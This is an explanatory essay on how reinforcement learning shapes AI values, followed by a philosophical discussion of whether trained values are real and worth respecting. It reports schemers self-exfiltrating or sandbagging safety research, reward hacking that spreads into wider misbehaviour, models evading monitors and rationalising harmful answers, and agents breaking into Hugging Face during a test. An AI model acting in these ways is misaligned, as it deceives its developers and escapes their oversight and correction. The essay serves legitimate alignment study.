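*Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Developers can sometimes distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants influence by running an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. The agent that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while the one that wants influence refuses because accepting could get it removed from deployment.

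*Schemers* have a goal, such as making paperclips, that influence in deployment would help them achieve. They seek reward in training only as a means to that goal, so they may stop when they find a better way to achieve it. A schemer might try to copy itself to another computer or deliberately do safety research badly, and the company might catch it and retrain it. Schemers therefore earn full reward only if they avoid such risks.

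A *kludge* is a set of narrower motivations that together lead to well-rewarded behaviour. For example, an agent might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing its reader when it writes prose. Anthropic researchers have found a model roughly like this, which cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. People also seem closest to this type, because they have many separate wants.

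A patchwork of narrow motivations works badly in situations that none of them covers. If the model can still predict what would earn reward there, training will tend to strengthen a more general motivation, much as a language model learns general patterns instead of memorizing each text. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

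These agents can behave identically in training but are likely to behave very differently in deployment. A schemer would probably try to gain long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris consider easier to control. A patchwork might behave much as it did in training, or one of its motivations might become dangerous when an opportunity arises.

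The model that follows the company's intentions loses ten points on the wrong tests, so it does not earn full reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this problem to be common because developers find it hard to reward exactly what they want, especially when tasks are difficult.

### How a lower score can win

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian reasoning, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on evidence. Reward corresponds to the evidence, and the "prior" covers everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. The prior can outweigh a difference in reward.

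Pretraining gives some motivations a head start. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the coding model tries to follow the company's intentions in 99% of its attempts and tries only to pass the tests in 1%. If shares grow in proportion to reward, as in natural selection, each round multiplies the odds of test-passing by 100/90, or about 1.11. Test-passing then makes up about 8% of attempts after 20 rounds, half after about 44, and about 85% after 60. The model the company gets therefore depends on when it stops training.

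The model may also never discover how to earn the extra points. A model that wanted to pass the tests but never thought of writing a wrong program would earn 90, the same as the model that followed the company's intentions. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward.

Simplicity can favor either motivation. Wanting tests to pass is a single motivation that covers all 100 tasks. A model could also earn 100 points by following the company's intentions except when a test is wrong, but this takes two motivations and the ability to recognize wrong tests. If the network already tries to do as asked, and the exception is hard to represent, the simplest result may be a model that follows the company's intentions on every task and earns 90.

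An AI could have a vast number of long-term goals, and almost any of them would make it a schemer, whereas there are far fewer ways to be a fitness-seeker. This is a reason to expect training to produce schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the task in front of it, and training may favour agents that save time by skipping this step. A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward might also lose its original goal through disuse and end up wanting reward instead.

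Developers then test the trained models and decide which to deploy. If they discard every model that misbehaves when a test gives it the chance, they may reject a reward-seeking model and keep one that earned ten points fewer in training. This selection is risky, though, because a competent scheming model will try to pass the tests. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they may also teach it to recognize tests.

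### Reflection and culture

The behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI might change its own motivations. Mallen has since written that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of what AIs end up wanting, and that he wishes the original essay had made this clearer. A person who grew up craving status can decide that status isn't worth having and try to care about it less. Natural selection helps explain the craving, but we would also need to know how the person reasoned to explain why it faded.

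Culture is a related omission. Much of what people want comes from ideas that spread from person to person, and these can work against reproduction, as vows of celibacy do. Copies of an AI could influence each other in a similar way if they could all read and write to a shared memory. Notes that the copies kept repeating would spread, even if they had nothing to do with reward. Mallen doubts that this matters much yet, because current systems tend to lose coherence over very long stretches of work, but he expects it to matter more as systems improve.

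The model is also less useful if the outcome depends heavily on the order of events. For example, if developers catch an AI using a crude trick early in training and penalize it a few times, the AI might never try a subtler version that would have escaped notice and earned more reward. The final rewards for each behaviour would not explain why the AI avoided the subtler version.

### Rewarding the means

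In the coding example, the tests were wrong by accident. A reward can also go wrong because people reward the steps toward what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for such a step can be disastrous.

In their example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where it receives no reward. From there it can sometimes reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per time step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and then returns to the ordinary state.

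Suppose the goal is worth 101 points, each step on the stepping stone loses 1 point, and the agent waits 98 time steps on average before it can reach the stepping stone. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and earns 101 − 1 = 100 points, or 1 point per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 points for each step on the stepping stone. Under this faulty reward, the full cycle earns (101 + 5)/100 = 1.06 points per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The best policy under the faulty reward is to stay there forever, which loses 1 point per step under the true reward and is the worst possible result. Any stepping-stone reward above about 1.02 points, or about 1% of the goal's value, has this effect.

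The problem arises when the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay at, or keep returning to, a step that leads to it. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people's judgments. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the function rewarded it for being in a promising position.

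Common methods of learning from human judgments can easily mistake what is useful for what is good in itself. People compare two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, partly because of what they expect to happen next, but the method assumes they judged only what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by expected future reward and each comparison covers a single step, the learned reward function will, given enough data, measure how promising each state is rather than how good it is in itself.

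Rewarding the means can help. Singh and colleagues' simulated animals, for example, did best with a built-in dislike of thirst. The proofs by Marklund and colleagues concern the policy that earns the most reward, which a trained model may not find. Even if the model does stay on the ladder, we can't infer that it values being there.

### When cheating spreads

Training on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others, even when the change earns no reward. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where a model learns a narrow kind of misbehaviour in training and then misbehaves more widely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's coding tasks with reinforcement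 learning. Once the model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also misbehaved in unrelated safety tests.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar pattern in Meta's publicly available Llama-3.3-70B model. Misbehaviour rose clearly when the model began to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to cheat. This suggests that cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the rise.

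In Sober's terms, there was selection for cheating and apparently selection of other misbehaviour along with it. This could have happened as it did in the small language model that learned to act as "Alice", where rewarding one of Alice's habits brought out another because the model had learned the two together. Pretraining text may link cheating with other kinds of dishonesty in the same way.

If so, weakening the link should reduce the spread. *Inoculation prompting* tries to do this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a version for finetuning on examples, where the training prompts ask for code that works on the given test cases but fails on other inputs. Developers leave this request out when they use the model. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted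 behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills.

Jose and Stastny's prompts presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Models trained with them still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the tests for wider misbehaviour as models that had never cheated. The behavioural selection model offers an explanation. If the instructions in our example say to pass every test, even a wrong one, a model that follows instructions earns 100 points instead of 90, so it no longer has to become dishonest or disobedient to earn full reward.

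A further reason may be that the push toward a rewarded option shrinks as that option becomes more probable. In the earlier example of a policy with two options, the push was proportional to 1 minus the rewarded option's current probability. If a model cheats 5% of the time, rewarding a cheat produces a push of 0.95. If a prompt asks for cheating and the model already complies 90% of the time, the push is only 0.10, so training changes the model less. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts work better as inoculation if they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, which fits this explanation.

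Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating with synthetic documents instead of prompts. The model seemed to accept the new view, in that it said cheating was compatible with good behaviour, defended this in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet when it learned to cheat, the misbehaviour still spread. Højmark and colleagues used similar documents to plant beliefs that did change how o3 acted. But a belief that a model can state and defend evidently doesn't have the same effect in training as an instruction in the prompt when it acts.

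Inoculation may also hide some misbehaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models still misbehave under some prompts, which developers could miss if they tested only with ordinary ones. Developers can also try to stop the cheating itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected cheating in a small model, Qwen3-4B. With the best methods, the model performed about as well as one trained on tasks that left no opportunity to cheat.

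Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model misaligned in other ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, including on tasks unlike those in training, but neither became egregiously misaligned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise found no case of o3 taking on a villainous character when it misbehaved.

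How a model learns to cheat may affect how much it misbehaves. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result with openly available models and tasks. The most extreme misbehaviour occurred when the prompt told the model about the tricks, but misbehaviour was more frequent in some of the runs that taught it the tricks through documents. Yudelson and Ivanov relied on reinforcement learning alone. These studies also differ in their models and tasks, so we can't yet tell which difference matters most.

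### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Developers also try to give models good values directly. In *character training*, they write a document, often called a constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such a character survives when later training rewards the opposite behavior.

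Researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The original model rarely chose these cheeses or favoured American companies, so the researchers could easily see whether the training had worked. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then with rewards from another AI that judged how well the model followed the rules. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

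Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded both the character-trained models and the original model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind had risen from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models had reached 60%, and they roughly caught up by step 120. When the researchers also kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65%.

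Something about character training other than the rule against harm seems to have delayed the change. A model that had gone through character training without this rule took about as long to start changing.

For 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One argued that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". The original model often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem.

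Khursheed and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, and conclude that the models had learned to interpret their rules narrowly rather than forgotten them. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar possibility for coding models. A model that loses points for honest work on an incorrect test might come to believe that the developers want it to pass incorrect tests, rather than come to want to cheat. In that case, convincing it otherwise should stop the behaviour. But when Khursheed and colleagues reminded their models of the constitution, the refusals did not return, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The written reasoning may also be a by-product of the new behaviour rather than its cause.

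In another experiment, the models trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. On another set, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

Parts of the character survived later training. After the same coding training, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more often on an honesty test, but barely affected the character-trained models. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training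 did not oppose it.

The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, one said that the model should follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from America's interests. Models trained on all three versions learned the new misbehaviour. This is a narrow test of whether reasons help, because it used one small model, trained it once on each version, and made the later training deliberately artificial. Other research has found that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to reinterpret them, and that character training can last when later rewards don't oppose it.

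### How long learned restraint lasts

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to ask how long learned restraint should last. Their work was partly prompted by an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured success only by whether a piece of text was captured from a target program. Brennan, Lo and Zhao acknowledge that these facts don't show how the agents came to behave as they did.

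In their model, many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each round the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of rounds, a single copy is most likely to reproduce if it always finishes the task. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule.

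Brennan and colleagues call it *socialization* when an agent learns this balance from what humans reward. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a count for each kind of situation, and the share of copies that finish the task is

(1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + total times either action was rewarded)

Suppose humans have rewarded the agent 100 times for following the rule in some situation and never for breaking it. The share of copies that break the rule is then 1/102, or about 1%. Developers then move the agent to a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. After 12 rounds there, the share is 13/114, or about 11%. After 100 rounds, it is 101/202, or half.

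The agent therefore takes as many rounds to reverse what it learned from humans as it took to learn it. The first violation comes much sooner, because the chance of one grows with every round. After 100 rounds with humans, this chance is roughly n/100 in the nth round of the new training, so the expected number of violations in the first n rounds is about n²/200. At least one violation becomes more likely than not when this number reaches 0.69, after about 12 rounds. The table gives the results when an evaluator checks one copy per round.

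| Rounds in which humans rewarded following the rule | Task-only rounds until half the copies break the rule | Task-only rounds until a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much experience with humans delays the reversal by a factor of 100, but the first violation by a factor of only about nine. A company that runs many copies at once will see a violation even earlier.

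A strong prior gives more protection. Suppose the agent starts as though it had already seen the rule rewarded 10,000 times. After the same 100 rounds with humans, it takes about 119 task-only rounds for a violation to become likely and about 10,100 to reverse the agent's behaviour. But an agent with such a prior would also be slow to learn that the rule was mistaken.

All this depends on the agent remembering its earlier experience. If each new round instead moves its behaviour a tenth of the way toward whatever has just earned reward, seven task-only rounds will reverse that behaviour, however long humans trained it before. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that learned to predict which action would earn reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only rounds in each situation. Networks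 that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such rounds.

The model depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to recognize each kind of situation and see which action earned reward, and it can't influence that outcome. It can only finish the task or follow the rule, and can't ask for clarification. The exact numbers also come from an ideal learner that counts, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models work this way. In the counting model, only experience with a kind of situation protects the agent's behaviour there. The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues suggests that language models differ in this respect, because character training slowed the rise in harmful answers even without a rule against harm.

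### The same rewards, different values

Suppose two companies use the same 100 coding tasks and the same rewards, including the ten wrong tests. One starts with a model that already tries hard to do as asked, tells it during training to pass every test, and mixes examples of good conduct into all its later training. The other starts with a model that often thinks about its grader, tells it to write correct programs, and ends with a long period of training that counts only passing tests. We should expect the second model to care more about passing tests and less about what its users want, even though the reward function is the same. To predict what either model will value, we would need to know how it started, which behaviours it tried, what instructions it had when it earned its rewards, what training came afterwards, and which earlier versions the company tested and discarded.

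## Do values with an indifferent origin count as real, and does the origin lower their worth?

The fact that a model came out of training doesn't by itself show that it has no values. A sceptic could say that neither company's model cares about anything, because a model only does what its training made it do, but the same reasoning would apply to people. Natural selection values nothing, so if a process without values could only produce things without values, a parent who sits up with a sick child would value nothing either.

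The human case doesn't show that a model has values, though. Natural selection also produced *E. coli*, which barely steers, and reinforcement learning produced the CoinRun agent, which may have had only a tendency to move right. Since both processes can produce things that don't value anything, we have to look at the product itself, and philosophers disagree about what to look for.

### What it takes to value something

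On a *functional* account, an agent values an outcome if the outcome plays the right part in guiding what the agent does. The working test for a valuer is functional. Researchers can apply it to animals and programs without knowing whether they experience anything, but it may be too easy to pass. A self-driving car's planning program represents the destination, finds another road when one is closed, and accepts a slower trip for a smoother ride. The program may well count as valuing both arrival and comfort under this test, yet many people would say that nothing matters to the car.

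On other accounts, an agent values something only if getting or losing it can please or distress the agent. This requirement explains the doubt about the car, but nobody has an agreed test for feeling in a machine. A language model is trained on many descriptions of joy and grief, so it could produce more of them whether or not it feels anything. A denial of feeling would be no more informative if developers had trained the model to give one.

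A third group of accounts requires reflective endorsement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. The craving moves him, but he doesn't endorse it, so in this sense he doesn't value the drug. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a related distinction between basic evaluative tendencies and full evaluative judgements. A bird may feel a pull toward feeding its young, and a chimpanzee may feel that a favour calls for a favour in return. People can also put such a pull into words, step back from it and ask whether it is a good reason to act.

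| Case | Functional test | Requires feeling | Requires endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's planner, arriving | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Bird, feeding its young | Yes, if it adapts its means | Probably | No |
| Frankfurt's addict, the drug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parent, the child's health | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We may not need the same account for every purpose. We can predict what a model will do if we know what it steers toward. Whether we harm a model by frustrating it seems to depend much more on whether it feels anything, and whether we can reason it out of a value depends on whether its reflection affects its behaviour. None of these accounts refers to the agent's origin.

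### A trait's function and its bearer's goal

Some philosophers think history does matter. Ruth Millikan argues that the *function* of a trait is the effect that explains why earlier copies of it survived and spread. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were passed on because they pumped. She applies the same idea to mental states. When a frog snaps at a small dark moving thing, its brain state is about food, because the mechanism spread by catching food. If the thing is a lead pellet, the frog has made a mistake. It would be hard to explain why this is a mistake from the frog's present wiring alone, since the wiring responds to pellets and flies alike.

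Fred Dretske gives learning within one lifetime a similar role. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone. Some state in its brain was already correlated with the tone, and because of that correlation, learning made the state a cause of the pressing. Dretske says the state thereby acquired the function of indicating the tone. In a related account of desire, he says a rat's hunger is a desire for food because, while the rat is hungry, food reinforces whatever the rat did to get it.

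If they are right, training could be what makes a model's internal states about anything, so "it was only trained" is a mistaken reason to dismiss those states. But their view also seems to lead to implausible conclusions. Parental love spread because it led to more copies of the parents' genes, so perhaps parents really want copies of their genes. Likewise, a model's habit of writing correct programs survived because it earned reward, so perhaps the model really wants reward.

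The reply is that a trait's function is different from its bearer's goal. A function is an effect that explains why the trait exists, while a goal is something the agent represents and pursues. Street compares the judgement that we should help those who help us with the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. To an evolutionary biologist, both link a situation to a response that helped ancestors reproduce. The judgement does this by leading someone to see a friend's past help as a reason to help in return, and that reason is about the friend, not reproduction.

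Theories like Millikan's don't have to imply that every desire is about spreading genes. Every trait that selection favours ultimately contributes to reproduction. If that most distant effect determined what a mental state was about, a frog's hunger and its fear of herons would both be about frog genes. A useful theory has to be based on a more immediate effect that distinguishes them. Millikan holds that a desire's function is to help bring about the thing desired.

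A model's training history similarly leaves open what its habits are "for". Writing working programs went along with passing tests, satisfying the grader and getting a high score, and the history doesn't settle which of these the habit is for. Fodor raised the same problem about polar bears. A late checkpoint of o3 gave better evidence, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about what its grader wanted. A model can have reward as a goal, but only if it represents reward and acts to get it.

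Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk and act as he did, but it would have no history of selection or learning. Strict history-based theories imply that it has no beliefs or desires, at least at first. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject such theories. Someone living with the copy would also predict its behavior better by assuming that it had desires, such as wanting dinner.

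### When an origin counts against a belief

People who grant that a model has values may still think less of those values because of their origin. The usual objection is that this commits the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a belief or practice merely by its origin. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, and gives the example of someone who rejects smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and doesn't depend on the Nazis. Someone who thinks parental love is worthless because it spread genes makes the same mistake, and so does someone who trusts a model's values merely because people wrote its training text.

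An origin can still matter. Suppose you believe that it is noon because a clock shows twelve, and then learn that the clock stopped last week. It may be noon anyway, but you have lost your reason for thinking so. *Debunking Arguments*, a university course page, sets out the steps of such reasoning:

1. Some cause explains why we hold a belief.
2. That cause does not track whether the belief is true.
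3. If we hold a belief because of a cause that doesn't track its truth, we aren't justified in holding it.

The conclusion is that we lack justification for the belief, not that the belief is false. The argument also depends on there being a truth, independent of our reasons for believing it, that the cause of the belief could track or miss. A mere desire can't be true or false, so this kind of argument applies to the judgement that something is *worth* wanting.

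### Street's dilemma

Street makes a much broader argument of this kind against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Realists think, for example, that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it and still did after careful thought.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, mostly by shaping the basic tendencies behind their judgements. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If people had evolved more like lions, Street argues, our considered views about killing infants would probably be different. Realists must then explain how this influence relates to the moral truth, and she thinks both possible answers fail.

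If selection had no relation to the truth about what matters, it pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda. We could have arrived at the truth only by luck. As a rough illustration, if selection settled our answers to 20 independent yes-or-no questions about what matters without regard to the truth, we would have about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. Reflection wouldn't fix this, because we can only test some of our values against others, and all of them came from the same source.

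If there is a relation, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street replies that science has a better explanation. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't rely on moral truths. It also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Realists can hardly say that this tendency spread because outsiders matter less.

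Knut Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* offers a realist reply that doesn't require our ancestors to have detected truths about value. Selection led them to pursue food, sex and their children's welfare partly by making these things pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, selection made these things good for us by the same process that made us value them. It would then be no coincidence that we are right to think a good dinner is worth having.

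Evolution presumably also gave us the belief that pleasure is good, but Skarsaune avoids assuming that it's true by considering both possibilities. If pleasure isn't usually good and pain isn't usually bad, he argues, then many or most of our beliefs about value are probably false, and realists can admit it without embarrassment. He also thinks that selection has less influence on our beliefs where pleasure and pain aren't involved. Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, for example, and many people reject favouring their own group.

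Street had argued that pain is bad only because the creature in pain takes it to be bad, which would make its badness depend on an attitude. Skarsaune answers that leading realists never denied this, since they claim that value is independent of our *judgements*, not of whether something hurts. The reply seems fair, though it gives up the strictest form of realism that Street was attacking.

Other critics attack different steps of evolutionary debunking arguments. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* challenges the evolutionary hypotheses these arguments rely on.

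Street herself gives up realism. On the view she sketches, what we have reason to do depends on which of our values would survive scrutiny in light of the others. This would explain why selection led us to the correct belief that breaking a bone is bad, since selection also produced the attitudes that make it bad. People can still be wrong. Someone who despises outsiders is mistaken if that attitude wouldn't survive scrutiny in light of their other values. The drawback is that a creature with very different values that fit together on reflection would be making no mistake, however horrible its behaviour seemed to us.

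The evolutionary debunking argument is hard to use selectively. Guy Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that debunking presupposes objective moral truths, and that Street's sweeping version is incompatible with using evolution to discredit only particular moral views. Someone who cites evolution against loyalty to family has to explain why it doesn't also count against compassion for strangers.

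### Evolved values and trained values

Street says that any cause, not just natural selection, raises the dilemma if it has shaped enough of our values and science can explain its effects better without mentioning independent moral truths. Training seems to meet both conditions. It shapes nearly everything about a language model, and if a model judges that lying is wrong, we can explain that judgment by the text it was trained on and the answers its developers rewarded.

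However, that explanation includes people who already thought lying was wrong, and no such people guided natural selection. Trainers can give a model values that match their own much more reliably than chance would, so how good the model's values are depends on how good the trainers' are. Suppose the trainers are right about 80% of yes-or-no moral questions, and the model copies their answer 90% of the time, with its copying errors unrelated to their mistakes. The model is right when it copies a correct answer or miscopies a wrong one, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. If the trainers are right only half the time, the model is also right half the time, however accurately it copies them. Training can therefore pass on any tendency people have to answer moral questions correctly, but copying alone doesn't create that tendency.

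Skarsaune's reply is also harder to apply to a model, because it depends on selection having made us *enjoy* what it made us value. Reward in training is a number in a formula, and nobody has shown that a high reward feels good to a model. If a model feels nothing, getting what it values won't be good for it the way dinner is good for a hungry person.

On Street's view, a model's reasons would depend on its own attitudes, if it has any, and its trainers' intentions would have no special authority in determining those reasons. A model that wanted paperclips, and would still want them after reflection, would have reason to make them, though people would have their own reasons to stop it.

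Unlike evolution, trainers have aims, and a model can fail to meet them. A coding model that cheats on its tests has failed by its developers' standards, but those standards may themselves be bad. A criminal who trains a model to defraud pensioners has also failed if the model refuses. Dog breeders who selected for aggression got what they wanted, but that didn't make the aggression good. In many cases the trainers don't hold the value that training produces. For example, nobody wanted the agent in Montezuma's Revenge to spend its time on the top rung of a ladder.

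Natural selection is the clearest example of how little a value's origin tells us about its worth. It favoured caring for one's children and repaying kindness, and in lions it favoured killing another male's cubs. Each behaviour spread because it helped the animals that had it reproduce. If this origin made care worthless, it would make cruelty worthless too, and we still couldn't explain why one is better than the other without considering what each does to the young.

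### Respect for unfamiliar values

An AI could have values that are real but very unlike ours. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano calls such an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor is worth at least 0.9.

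Christiano argues that we might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still be unhappy with what it would do with the universe. He notes that people who expect to welcome whatever AI does tend to compare AI with our children. He says comparing it with a corporation would be just as accurate, and he finds it far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through space would be worth anything. He also warns that developers will be able to build AIs that seem sympathetic whether or not they deserve sympathy.

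He uses the golden rule to argue for respecting some unfamiliar values. He would hesitate to harm aliens for the benefit of people on Earth, much as he would hesitate to harm one country for the benefit of another. If an AI had arisen in the same way as civilizations like ours, our positions would be symmetrical, and he would find this argument extremely compelling. He imagines running evolution in a simulation until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then handing that civilization control. If every civilization did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, which he thinks would be better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

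A selfish civilization could accept such a gift and never offer one, so Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilization first and handing over control only if it would do the same for others. He admits that the plan is wildly impractical. It also relies less on shared origins than it first seems to, because it tests what the civilization values. One commenter objected that anyone willing to hand over the universe this way must be hoping that the new owners' values are close enough to ours.

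A shared origin could still be evidence of shared values. Creatures that evolved in groups may well have learned to cooperate, as we did. Current language models didn't evolve in groups, but they learned from an enormous amount of text written by humans, who did, so it is hard to say whether their origin is closer to ours than an alien's would be.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs, by flourishing on their own terms, might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but he was very unsure and thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that very low estimates often come from the stereotype of the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips. Christiano still prefers an aligned AI because it would leave people time to work out what they want before doing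 anything irreversible.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith uses the same imaginary AI, Clippy, to ask how we should treat agents whose values seem pointless to us. He describes people who are kind and law-abiding but spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their back gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we would a stamp collector. Being nice, in his sense, means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it, even if we see no value in it.

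This has limits. Carlsmith doesn't think sadists should have their way, or that respect for others' wishes is the whole of ethics. He also separates two fears about AI that people often confuse. An AI that kills people and takes their property violates the basic rules that let people with different values live together, while one that follows those rules but gains most of the influence over the future is a competitor. If the paperclip lovers lawfully came to own nearly every galaxy and filled them with paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder.

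Carlsmith thinks that if we come to share the world with AIs that matter morally, we should be ready to give them some say in its future, and his argument doesn't depend on their sharing our origin. Excluding them merely because they aren't human would be prejudice, and if having different values were enough to exclude them, we would have to exclude many people too. He is even open to tolerating sophisticated agents that aren't conscious, partly because he doubts that our concept of consciousness will survive scrutiny. Aliens with a different idea of which inner workings matter might decide that we don't deserve moral consideration.

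Respecting an agent's wishes is different from thinking that what it values is good, and Carlsmith adds that respect alone could leave a future without love, joy or beauty. We seem able to judge an agent's values by their content alone. A person in pain gains as much from a helper that evolved to care as from one that learned to care in training, provided both really care and will go on caring. Agreeing on a standard for judging content is harder. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* proposes considering the interests of all sentient beings, then wonders whether even this standard is too human.

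The origin of a value can also help us learn its content. Suppose two models both say they value honesty. Developers rewarded one for telling the truth even when nobody could check, and penalized the other only for lies that a monitor caught. They may answer our questions identically, but we have much more reason to worry about what the second will do when the monitor is off.
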